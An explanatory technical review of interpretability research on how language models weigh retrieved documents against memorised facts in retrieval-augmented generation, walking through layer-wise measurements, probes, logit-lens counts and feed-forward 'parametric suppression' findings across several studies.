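# How language models combine retrieved documents with memorised facts, layer by layer

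## How a transformer answers a question with a document in its prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A search program called the retriever fetches a few documents that look related to the user's question and places them in the prompt next to the question and an instruction. The model then writes its answer. Developers use RAG because a model's training covers rare subjects thinly and stops at some date, while a document collection can grow every day.

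Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the method as a draw from a conditional distribution:

`ŷ ~ p_θ(Y | I, q, S_q)`

The answer `ŷ` depends on the instruction `I`, the question `q`, the set of retrieved documents `S_q` and the model's weights `θ`, which were fixed in training. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. The everyday word for this is "memory". To find out what a model remembers, researchers ask it the question without any document. Yeh and Li call a question easy for a given model if the model answers it correctly this way, and hard if it does not.

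Suppose a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the model would have answered "Canberra" without it. This is a knowledge conflict, and the model's answer gives a clue to which source it used. If the document also said Canberra, the answer would give no such clue, so many experiments use doctored documents. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents that a retriever actually finds, and that synthetic datasets overstate their impact. Often only one source has the answer, because the model never learned the fact or the document doesn't contain it. Yeh and Li call a document relevant if it contains the answer or directly supports it, distracting if it resembles the question without supporting an answer, and random if it is unrelated to the question.

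The output alone often doesn't show whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memorised facts, so researchers have examined the model's internal states. Some report that the final layers move back towards the answer the model would have given without the document.

### One pass through the model

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

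Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions to the current one; a mask stops any position from reading later ones. The feed-forward network (FFN), which many papers call the MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, which Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, write as:

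`h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + u_l`

Here `h_l` is the hidden state, the vector at one position after layer `l`; `a_l` is the output of that layer's attention block, and `u_l` is the output of its FFN. The FFN computes `u_l` from `h_(l-1) + a_l`, so its input includes what the attention heads have just added. Researchers call the running sum at one position the residual stream. A layer can remove what an earlier layer added to it only by adding a vector that cancels it.

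After the last layer, `L`, the model multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix `W_U`, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, or logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. Because the final hidden state is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum as well:

`z_L ≈ W_U h_0 + Σ W_U a_l + Σ W_U u_l`

with `h_0` for the token's starting vector. The equality is approximate because the model rescales the hidden state before multiplying, and the amount of rescaling depends on the whole sum. Ma and colleagues treat this step as locally linear, which is common practice.

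The model predicts the next token at every position, but only the prediction at the last position is used, because at earlier positions the next token is already in the prompt. The last position's prediction gives the first token of the answer. It is also the only position from which the attention heads can attend to the entire prompt, including both the document and the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the final hidden state at this position is one linear projection away from the first answer token's logits. Most of the relevant studies therefore measure the last prompt token. This approach is limited because each run yields only one token. For a longer answer, the model appends each new token and runs again, so each later token depends on a different hidden state.

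The last token of the prompt depends on the type of model. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Software usually wraps a question to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the last prompt token is typically a marker and not a word of the question. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes its measurements at this point, after the template. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version therefore means comparing two sets of weights and often two different final tokens.

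### An invented example with four layers

The numbers below are invented. A four-layer model is asked where a firm has its head office. The document in the prompt gives Lyon, but the model's training data gave Paris. The scores for Lyon and Paris both start at zero, and each layer's attention and FFN together add to them through the output matrix.

| Layer | Added to Lyon (document) | Added to Paris (memory) | Lyon so far | Paris so far |
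| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

In layer 2, the attention heads bring in the document's answer, Lyon, which leads after layers 2 and 3. If the model stopped after layer 3, a softmax over Lyon and Paris would give Lyon about 82%. Layer 4 reverses this, and the model answers "Paris", also at about 82%.

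Layer 4 raises the score for Paris and lowers the score for Lyon. The increase alone would have been enough to put Paris ahead, by 5.0 to 4.0. If layer 4 added only 0.5 to Paris instead of 2.5, the totals would be 3.5 for Lyon and 3.0 for Paris. The model would then give the document's answer, Lyon, even though the last layer still pushed towards the memorised answer. A study that measures only this late push therefore hasn't measured whether the model gives the memorised answer.

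### How a memorised fact reaches the last position

The table doesn't show where the 2.5 for Paris comes from. The standard account of factual recall was developed between 2021 and 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2021 proposal that FFNs act as key-value memories, in which an incoming pattern (the key) triggers a stored output (the value), and to 2022 experiments that located factual associations inside FFNs.

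*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version. It studies two older base models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

The process starts at the last token of the subject's name. Over the early and middle layers, the hidden state there gathers facts about the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Geva and colleagues passed these states through the output matrix and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. The early FFNs add most of these facts. Zeroing FFN outputs in ten consecutive early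 layers cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

The fact must then reach the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation ("is owned by") lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject, at somewhat higher layers, lowered it by up to 60%. So the relation arrives first, and then attention heads extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject position. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for FFNs.

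Information from a document can reach the last position only through attention, because no other part of the network moves information between positions. One well-studied route is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. On the standard account, memorised facts travel through attention too, so the division between attention and FFNs does not match the division between document and memory. Some memorised facts also seem to be stored in attention heads. Geva and colleagues found the link between subject and answer in the weights of an attention head in 30.2% of the GPT-2 cases where attention delivered the answer, and in 39.3% of such cases for GPT-J.

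Newer work supports this outline but disputes how the work is divided between FFNs and attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two active sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports recall experiments on 17 models. Early FFNs dominated in most of the GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also mattered a great deal, in some tests more than the FFNs, and the cause remains unclear. Augenstein describes consistent results from her own group, which could remove most neurons from the FFN layers it analysed without changing the predictions much.

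The last step also now looks more complicated. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), no single head looks up the answer. Some heads respond to the subject and others to the relation, and several promote attributes other than the one requested. The model reaches the right answer because the heads' combined contributions favour it. Wei and colleagues distinguish the information that specifies which fact is needed from the fact itself. In a small Qwen model, changing the first kind of information altered the answer at earlier layers but had much less effect at later ones, where the answer depended more on the fact already formed. Gemma showed a partly similar pattern and Llama showed no sustained one. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still presents FFN recall followed by attention as the idealised case. That seems about right as a first sketch, but it needs checking in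 any particular model, especially Qwen. The core experiments, by Geva and colleagues and by Choe and colleagues, also used short prompts with no document in them.

### Instruments for reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the model:

`logits_l = W_U h_l`

In the invented example, the logit lens would return the two running totals. It shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at layer `l`, but not whether later layers use that information. It also assumes that the middle layers store information in a format the output matrix can decode, which is often untrue of early layers; *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the top-ranked early readings hard to trust. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to each layer's state. Because researchers train that correction to match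 the model's final output, Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide intermediate steps.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

`cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)`

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Yeh and Li use it to compare the model's hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. It measures how much the document changes the direction of the whole state, but not whether that change is relevant to the answer. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the second number is what separates Lyon from Paris, they represent different answers.

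Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. Yeh and Li keep two of these directions and plot the final-layer state of the last prompt token, with one point per prompt. The plot can show that prompts with one type of document lie apart from the rest, but prompts that overlap in it may still differ along the directions it leaves out. One of those directions may determine the answer even if the states vary little along it.

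A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the prompt contains a relevant document. Accuracy well above a sensible baseline shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise.

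The remaining two instruments change the computation, so they can give evidence about causes. Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to an average value. If the answer changes, the component mattered. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a contribution, because another part of the network can carry the same information. In the invented example, removing layer 4 leaves Lyon ahead by 4.0 to 2.5. The effect of removing layer 2 is harder to predict. Deleting its row from the table isn't enough, because layers 3 and 4 would receive different inputs and compute different outputs.

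The results also depend on how attention is removed. When Choe and colleagues replaced the output of the most influential attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B with its output from a corrupted run, the effect they were tracking fell by only 8.25%. But when they zeroed early attention five layers at a time, recall dropped substantially.

Patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model answers with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it answers with "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and one position with the hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was sufficient to produce the answer in this setting. The result doesn't show that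 the state is the only route to the answer, or how the rest of the network built it.

For RAG, the natural pair of runs to patch between is one with the document and one without it. The first answer token depends only on the last prompt token's hidden state after the final layer, so replacing that state with the one from the no-document run always reproduces the no-document prediction, whatever the model did with the document. To learn how the model used the document, researchers need to patch earlier states, or the output of a single head or FFN.

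## The case that final hidden states return towards the no-document state

The most direct evidence that the last layers undo part of a document's effect comes from Yeh and Li. They gave three models the same questions with and without documents and compared the hidden states at the last prompt token, layer by layer. A relevant document moved the hidden state far from the no-document state in the middle layers, but the two states were close again in the last layers. Yeh and Li conclude that the final layers increasingly reflect parametric knowledge and reduce the influence of retrieved evidence (the late-layer claim).

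If the claim is right, a model takes in the document and then partly discounts it, even when its own memory is poor. That would be a problem for developers who use RAG to fill gaps in the model's memory.

### Questions and documents

The three models are Google's Gemma3-27B, Meta's Llama4-17B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. All have public weights, and the main experiments use their instruction-tuned versions. Yeh and Li drew 200 questions at random from each of four datasets. The last three columns of the table count the easy questions for each model, which are those it answered correctly without documents.

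| Dataset | Kind of question | Gemma | Llama4 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league questions | 150 | 158 | 159 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Questions that people typed into Google | 117 | 118 | 121 |
| PopQA | Questions about lesser-known facts, built from Wikidata | 66 | 93 | 152 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning | 155 | 140 | 140 |

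Gemma answered 66 PopQA questions correctly and Qwen answered 152. The StrategyQA counts overstate how much all three models have memorised, because guessing between yes and no gives the right answer about half the time.

The documents were 256-word chunks from MassiveDS, an open collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages and specialist texts. For each question, a retriever fetched the 20 best matches, and a language model labelled each one. Its instructions defined "relevant" broadly, to include documents that state the answer, strongly imply it, or supply one necessary step towards it. "Distracting" covers both documents that contradict the right answer and documents that only mention the same people or events.

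Yeh and Li checked a sample of 50 labels by hand. They agreed with the judge on every document it had labelled relevant, and found that fewer than 5% of those it had labelled distracting gave indirect help with the answer. A model also graded the answers as correct, incorrect or abstaining, and a human check of those grades found one disagreement in 50. The labels look good enough for the purpose, although 50 is a small sample.

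The example question is "Who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967?" The relevant document is a passage about guitar showmanship. It explains that Jimi Hendrix burned the guitar to upstage Pete Townshend and Keith Moon of The Who, who had been destroying their instruments. The distracting document is a blurb for a podcast episode. It mentions Monterey Pop, 1967 and "Magic Bus", a song by The Who, and invites listeners to smash things up and burn them, but it doesn't mention Hendrix. The random document is a list of anecdotes about film casting, starting with Warren Beatty.

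A retriever would fetch the podcast blurb because the blurb has the same festival, year and mood as the question. A system that matches texts by overall similarity has no good way of detecting that the name is missing.

A strength of the study is that Yeh and Li used realistic documents and did not edit them to plant false answers. But this means that when a question is easy and the document is relevant, the document and the model's memory normally support the same answer.

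### From layer 12 to layer 46

For every prompt, Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at several depths, then used PCA to plot the states in two dimensions. Their main plots show Llama4, which has 48 layers, on TriviaQA.

At layer 12, the hidden states for prompts with relevant, distracting and random documents largely overlap, while those for prompts without a document already lie far away. So at this depth the state depends much more on whether the prompt contains a document than on which document it is. For the Monterey question, the Hendrix passage and the film anecdotes would produce about the same state.

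By layer 23, the random documents have formed a separate cluster. Yeh and Li attribute this to the model detecting a coarse mismatch. It can distinguish film casting from burning guitars without determining what information is needed to answer the question.

Relevant and distracting documents stay mixed for much longer, until about layer 35. To separate the Hendrix passage from the podcast blurb, the model has to determine whether the text answers the question, since matching the subject doesn't help. Yeh and Li suspect that this takes deeper processing of meaning and some comparison with what the model already knows. The separation is still incomplete at the final layer, which fits the common experience that nearly on-topic documents do more harm than unrelated ones.

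After layer 35, the states for prompts with relevant documents drift towards the states for prompts without any document, and by layer 46 they are close. The late-layer claim rests on this movement. Yeh and Li call layer 35 a middle layer, but it lies almost three quarters of the way through the network, so the return happens in roughly the last quarter. It also begins at about the depth where the states for relevant and distracting documents start to diverge. One would expect the two to happen together if the model judges relevance partly by comparing the document with its memory, as Yeh and Li suspect.

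The states for random documents do not make the same return. They are still a long way from the no-document states at the end.

Yeh and Li include the same series of plots for Gemma and Qwen and for the other datasets. They also report the late return in the base versions of Gemma and Llama4, and take this as a sign that it comes from this kind of transformer rather than from instruction tuning.

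### Measuring the gap

Readers of a PCA plot have to judge by eye how close two clouds of points are, so Yeh and Li trained linear probes to tell the conditions apart and reported how far the states lay from each probe's decision boundary.

They first compressed each state to 16 numbers with PCA and scaled the result to length one. They trained the probe on 80% of the states and tested it on the remaining 20%, and they repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. A linear probe learns a list of weights `w` and an offset `b`. For a state `x`, the sign of `w · x + b` gives the probe's guess, such as "document" or "no document". The boundary is the flat surface on which that sum equals zero. The average distance of `N` test states from the boundary is:

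`d = (1/N) Σ |w · x_i + b| / ‖w‖`

Accuracy and distance measure different things. Accuracy can be perfect with a small `d` if the two groups sit just on either side of the boundary, and it will be poor if they overlap heavily.

Scaling hidden states to length one makes distances comparable across layers. Hidden states usually get longer as more blocks add to the residual stream, so without the scaling `d` could grow for that reason alone. The scaling also means that, if the boundary passes through the origin, the squared distance is roughly the share of a state's squared length that lies along the direction separating the two conditions. That share is about 29% at distance 0.54 and about 10% at 0.31.

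The table gives the distance between the hidden states of prompts with no document and those of prompts with a relevant document, at a middle layer and at the final layer.

| Dataset | Gemma | Llama4 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.25 |
| NQ | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| PopQA | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.31 |
| StrategyQA | 0.57 → 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

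The distance falls in all twelve cases, by 42% to 52% for Qwen and by 30% to 44% for Gemma. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the return, because it covers three separately trained models and four quite different types of question, and it doesn't depend on interpreting a plot.

The effect is much weaker in Llama4, whose distance falls by 25% on TriviaQA, by 13% on NQ and PopQA, and by only 4% on StrategyQA. The standard deviation over the ten training runs is at most 0.02 throughout the table, so even the StrategyQA drop from 0.46 to 0.44 is probably more than noise from training the probe. But repeated training doesn't show how much the figures would change with a different 200 questions, and a drop of 0.02 is too small to rely on. The convergence looks striking in the main plots, which show Llama4, but this model has the smallest fall of the three on every dataset.

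At the final layer, the probe still classifies whether the prompt contained a relevant document with accuracy close to 1.0. The late layers therefore reduce the document's effect on the state without removing it. Yeh and Li similarly describe the two conditions as still separable but close together.

Random documents provide a comparison for how close the final states are. On TriviaQA, the final-layer distance from the no-document state is 0.31 for Gemma, 0.43 for Llama4 and 0.25 for Qwen when the document is relevant, and 0.78, 0.71 and 0.54 when it is random. This difference counts against the explanation that the last layers make the states for all prompts similar because every prompt is about to produce the first word of a reply. If that were the whole explanation, random documents should also end up close to the no-document state. However, Yeh and Li do not report a middle-layer distance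 for random documents, so their figures can't show whether those states moved at all between the middle and final layers.

An early-layer probe for separating relevant from random documents did poorly with Gemma, scoring between 0.49 and 0.63, where 0.5 would be chance if the two groups were equal in size. With Qwen it reached 0.77 on PopQA and 0.76 on NQ. So at least in Qwen, some information about relevance is already available early on, and "overlap" is too strong a word. No probe tests relevant against distracting documents, so the claim that these two stay mixed until about layer 35 rests on the plots.

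The claim that the return is gradual also depends on the plots. The probes compare only one middle layer with the last layer, so they don't show how the state changes between them.

### Documents as confirmation

Yeh and Li interpret the return as a sign that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model has already memorised, especially on easy questions. Suppose a model would have answered "Jimi Hendrix" without a document, and the passage about guitar showmanship contains the same name. On this reading, the passage makes the model more confident in its answer but leaves its final hidden state nearly the same.

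One prediction of this reading is that the model should give its answer more confidently when it has the document. To test this, Yeh and Li took the questions that a model answered correctly both without documents and with a relevant one. For each answer, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to each token:

`s = (1/|ŷ|) Σ log p_θ(y_t | prompt, y_<t)`

Here `|ŷ|` is the number of tokens in the answer, and `y_<t` stands for the tokens before token `t`. The score is at most zero, and a higher score means more confidence. Suppose the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 without the document, and 0.95 and 0.99 with it. The score then rises from −0.16 to −0.03. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long.

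They then ran a paired t-test for each model and dataset. The t-statistic is the average change in the score divided by the standard error of that average, so a large positive value means the document reliably raised confidence.

| Dataset | Gemma | Llama4 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 3.1 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| NQ | −1.8 | −2.8 | 1.0 |
| PopQA | −1.3 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| StrategyQA | 14.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 |

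Seven of the twelve tests are significant in the predicted direction, so Yeh and Li are right by count that the test succeeds "most of the time". All five failures are on two datasets, NQ and PopQA. The prediction holds for every model on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, only for Llama4 on PopQA, and for no model on NQ.

Sample size may explain some of this. The t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, and Gemma started with only 66 easy PopQA questions. But Qwen had 152, and its result is no better. A small sample also cannot explain why four of the values are negative. Llama4's −2.8 on NQ would have been significant in a test in the opposite direction. On those questions, Llama4 was *less* confident in its correct answers when it had a document that supported them. A supporting document should not lower confidence, and Yeh and Li do not explain why it did.

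The test's successes are also ambiguous. A model that ignored its memory and copied the answer from the document would probably show higher confidence too, because text that has just appeared in the prompt is easy to predict. Higher confidence therefore doesn't favour the confirmation reading over the view that the model is using the document instead of its memory, though the absence of higher confidence can count against the confirmation reading.

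The PopQA results are also hard to explain as documents confirming what the model remembers. Gemma could answer only a third of the PopQA questions unaided, so for most of them it had no correct memory to confirm. Yet its probe distance on PopQA fell by 44%, about as much as on TriviaQA, where it could answer three quarters unaided. Yeh and Li report these distances for each dataset as a whole, without separating easy from hard questions. The late-layer claim can accommodate the PopQA result if the final layers give more weight to memory whether or not it is correct, but that would be a weakness in the model rather than confirmation. Yeh and Li do think this happens, and they expect the return to limit the value of retrieval for hard questions.

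### Links to what the models do

Yeh and Li measured the cosine similarity between the final-layer state for a prompt with a document and the state for the question alone. Models tended to answer when the two states were similar, and were more likely to abstain, with a reply such as "the document doesn't contain this information", when the similarity was low.

This makes it less likely that the final-layer distances are just an artifact of the measurement. It also suggests that part of the distance may reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline, rather than where the answer comes from.

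Yeh and Li also tested prompts with several documents, which are the normal case in practice. As long as one document was relevant, adding distracting or random ones barely moved the final state. For most combinations of model and dataset, a probe distinguished the mixed prompts from those with the relevant document alone with an accuracy of only 0.46 to 0.74. The exception was StrategyQA, where the probe reached 0.98 for Gemma and 0.93 for Llama4, so the extra documents do leave a clear trace on yes/no reasoning questions.

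Accuracy on easy questions also held up fairly well. On TriviaQA, Gemma answered 90.4% of its easy questions correctly with only a relevant document, 87.7% when random documents accompanied it and 82.6% when distracting ones did. Llama4's accuracy went from 89.8% to 90.6% with random documents and to 84.3% with distracting ones. Yeh and Li count this stability among the benefits of the late return, because if the final layers pull the state back towards the model's memorised knowledge, they also remove some of the noise that useless documents introduced. They conclude that developers can retrieve many documents, since one good one among them is usually enough.

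The stability is consistent with the late-layer claim, but selective attention could also explain it. A model whose attention heads found the one useful passage and ignored the rest would behave the same way, without help from memory. Yeh and Li themselves suggest that models attend selectively to informative documents, and the multi-document results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

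Fact-checking experiments provide some independent support for the idea that documents often confirm a verdict the model would have reached anyway. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models judge claims and cite their evidence, then removed the cited sentences and asked again. The models often kept the same verdict. The most active neurons also overlapped by 73.3% between prompts with evidence and prompts that told the model to rely on its own knowledge. These results show that the models relied on memory, but not whether they did so in the late layers.

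### One token position

The main limitation Yeh and Li name is that they studied only the last prompt token, not the tokens in the documents or the answer.

This matters more for some answers than for others. If a model replies to the Monterey question with just "Jimi Hendrix", the last prompt token's final state determines "Jimi", so the measurement is taken where the model selects the name. An instruction-tuned model may well start with "The guitarist who set fire to" instead. The last prompt token's state then has to produce "The", which it would do with or without the document, and the model selects the name several tokens later. At that point its attention heads can copy from the document again, even if the state at the end of the prompt had returned towards the no-document state.

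Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, fed finished answers to a model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and subtracted one final-layer state from the other at every answer token. They expected the states to change more, or more coherently, at tokens the documents support than at tokens a model had made up. They trained a classifier on these differences and corrected for influence that arrives through earlier answer tokens, because an answer may state a fact from the document early on and then build on it, so that later tokens depend on the document only indirectly. This method found unsupported tokens better than five existing methods on both benchmarks they tried. The final layer therefore still holds usable information at the answer tokens about what the document contributed.

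## The case that late feed-forward layers overwrite the document's answer

Yeh and Li found that final hidden states move back towards the no-document states, but they did not identify which part of the network causes this. Ma and colleagues propose that attention heads in the middle layers copy the document's answer to the last position. In their account, certain FFNs in the late layers then add memorised content to the same residual stream, and the document's answer no longer ranks first. They call this parametric suppression.

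"Overwriting" is a loose term, because an FFN can only add a vector to the residual stream. That vector can lower the score of the document's answer or raise the score of another answer by more. In the invented example with Lyon and Paris, layer 4 did both, and on the overwriting account its FFN would have caused most of the change.

To find FFNs that lower a token's score, Ma and colleagues take the dot product of the FFN's output with `w_t`, the token's row in the output matrix. An FFN suppresses token `t` if:

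`u_l · w_t < 0`

An FFN that only promotes a rival doesn't meet this condition, although it can change the answer just as well.

The account makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the document's answer is ahead of the memorised one in earlier layers and falls behind it later, which researchers can check by reading hidden states. The second is that late feed-forward layers cause this reversal by adding memorised content. Testing that properly requires changing those layers and measuring the effect on the answer.

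### Deleting the answer from the document

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LFD*, measured how much the answer text in a document matters at each layer. They gave Llama2-7B a question from NQ with a document that contained the answer, then deleted the text containing the answer and ran the model again. Both prompts contain a document, so the comparison is better controlled than one between a document and none, where the longer prompt may account for part of the difference.

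Their first measure, SimHidden, is the cosine similarity between the two runs at the last prompt token:

`SimHidden_l = h_l(P) · h_l(P̂) / (‖h_l(P)‖ ‖h_l(P̂)‖)`

Here `P` is the original prompt and `P̂` is the prompt without the answer text. A low value means the deletion changed the vector at layer `l` a lot. Sun, Xie and colleagues describe `h_l` as the FFN's output, but they also write that differences in it accumulate over the layers. That fits the running sum in the residual stream better than the output of a single FFN. If `h_l` is the running sum, SimHidden can't separate the effect of the FFNs from that of the attention heads.

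The second measure, DiffAttn, compares attention from the last prompt token with and without access to the answer text:

`DiffAttn_l = (1/M) Σ_m JSD(α_(l,m) ‖ α̂_(l,m))`

The layer has `M` heads, and `α_(l,m)` is the list of attention weights that head `m` gives to the prompt's tokens. To get `α̂_(l,m)`, Sun, Xie and colleagues set the head's scores for the answer text to minus infinity, so that those tokens get no weight and the others keep their relative weights. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

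If the other tokens keep their relative weights, DiffAttn for a single head depends only on the share of attention that the head originally gave to the answer text. With natural logarithms, a head that gives the answer text 25% of its attention scores 0.096, and a head that gives it 10% scores 0.036. DiffAttn therefore measures how strongly the last position attends to the answer and contains no information about memory.

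Deleting the answer made little difference to either measure in the first 14 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. SimHidden fell steadily from layer 15 to layer 26, then rose by up to 0.1 in layers 27 to 32. DiffAttn peaked at layer 21 and then declined by up to about 0.06, which is the difference between the two heads in the example above. On this basis, Sun, Xie and colleagues divide the network into layers for local context, layers for retrieving the document's information, and layers for using parametric knowledge.

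They report the same three stages for Llama2-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, and for three other models on both datasets.

| Model | Layers in total | SimHidden high | SimHidden falling | SimHidden rising again | DiffAttn peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–26 | 27–32 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–29 | 30–32 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1–16 | 17–27 | 28–30 | 20 |
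| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1–19 | 20–33 | 34–36 | 24 |

The rebound is good independent support for the late return that Yeh and Li found, since it appears in four other models with a different comparison. It is much shorter, though, taking only the last three layers in three of these four models, compared with roughly the last quarter of the network in Llama4.

Attention to the answer text peaks six to ten layers before the hidden states start to converge, and the states continue to move apart during those layers. The decline in attention therefore doesn't mark the point where memory takes over. The heads may have finished copying. Sun, Xie and colleagues allow for this when they write that late layers may be processing information the model has already captured from the document.

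Deleting the answer from the prompt shows that the answer text causes the differences in the middle layers. Sun, Xie and colleagues did not intervene on the FFNs in these measurements. They interpret the rebound as a sign that the model uses parametric knowledge in the last layers, but the rebound could have other causes.

The researchers also added 4, 8 or 12 irrelevant Wikipedia documents to the prompt, because earlier work had found that this can improve answers. With more than eight added documents, deleting the answer changed Llama2-7B's hidden states more, and with 12 the model's accuracy on NQ rose from 57% to 64%. The researchers suggest that irrelevant documents make the model focus on the answer text. But adding them lowered accuracy for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, so the benefit doesn't seem to be a general property of language models.

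### Correct answers that rank first and then lose

Ma and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer's token after every layer, because similarity between hidden states doesn't show which answer ranks higher. In 282 of 500 knowledge-conflict cases sampled from the NQ training set, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final prediction. In 154 of these, it reached first place in the intermediate layers and lost it later. In the other 128, it stayed first until the last layer.

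One example is the question "How many episodes in season 5 of Curse of Oak Island?" The dataset's answer is 111, which looks more like a total for the whole series than a count for one season. The intermediate layers strongly favoured 111, but the model answered "5".

This example clearly shows an answer losing its lead, but it is weak evidence that memory displaced it. The question contains the number 5, so an attention head could have copied it from there. Before attributing the "5" to memory, we would want to know whether the model also gives this answer without the document, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

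The count has similar gaps. Ma and colleagues don't name the model they used for it or explain how they identified the conflicts, although their later experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B. They describe the 282 as "over 56% of error cases", which implies that the model answered all 500 questions wrongly. If so, 56% is the share of wrong answers in which the correct one had ranked first at an earlier layer, and it can't show how often memorised facts override documents in general. The figure also has no baseline for how often incorrect candidates follow the same pattern. A model may promote several names or numbers from a document in turn, and some of the wrong ones probably also reach first place and then drop back.

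An answer's rank can change at a single layer even when its score changes gradually, so the 128 flips at the last layer do not necessarily contradict the gradual return that Yeh and Li describe. In the invented example, Lyon led by 1.5 after layers 2 and 3 and then lost. If its lead had shrunk a little at every layer, its rank would still have changed at only one of them.

The logit lens reads the hidden state after a layer's attention and FFN have both added to it, so the count can't be used to separate their effects. Ma and colleagues attribute the effect to the FFNs based on earlier work on where models store facts. They also test an intervention that takes a token the document supports and cancels the part of each suppressive FFN's output that lowers the token's score. Accuracy on NQ was highest when they cancelled exactly that part, and it dropped when they doubled the correction. This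 is evidence that FFN outputs suppress answers from the document. But the correction necessarily raises the score of a token chosen for its support in the document, so the improvement doesn't show that the cancelled part came from memory.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. Their prompts state a false capital and then ask for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". At each layer they compared the two answers:

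`Δ_l = log P(London) − log P(Warsaw)`

In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network, averaged over 500 prompts in each condition. So if the document's answer rises and then falls, it must do both there. This is compatible with the table above, where the answer text starts to matter about halfway through. An average can also hide flips in individual prompts.

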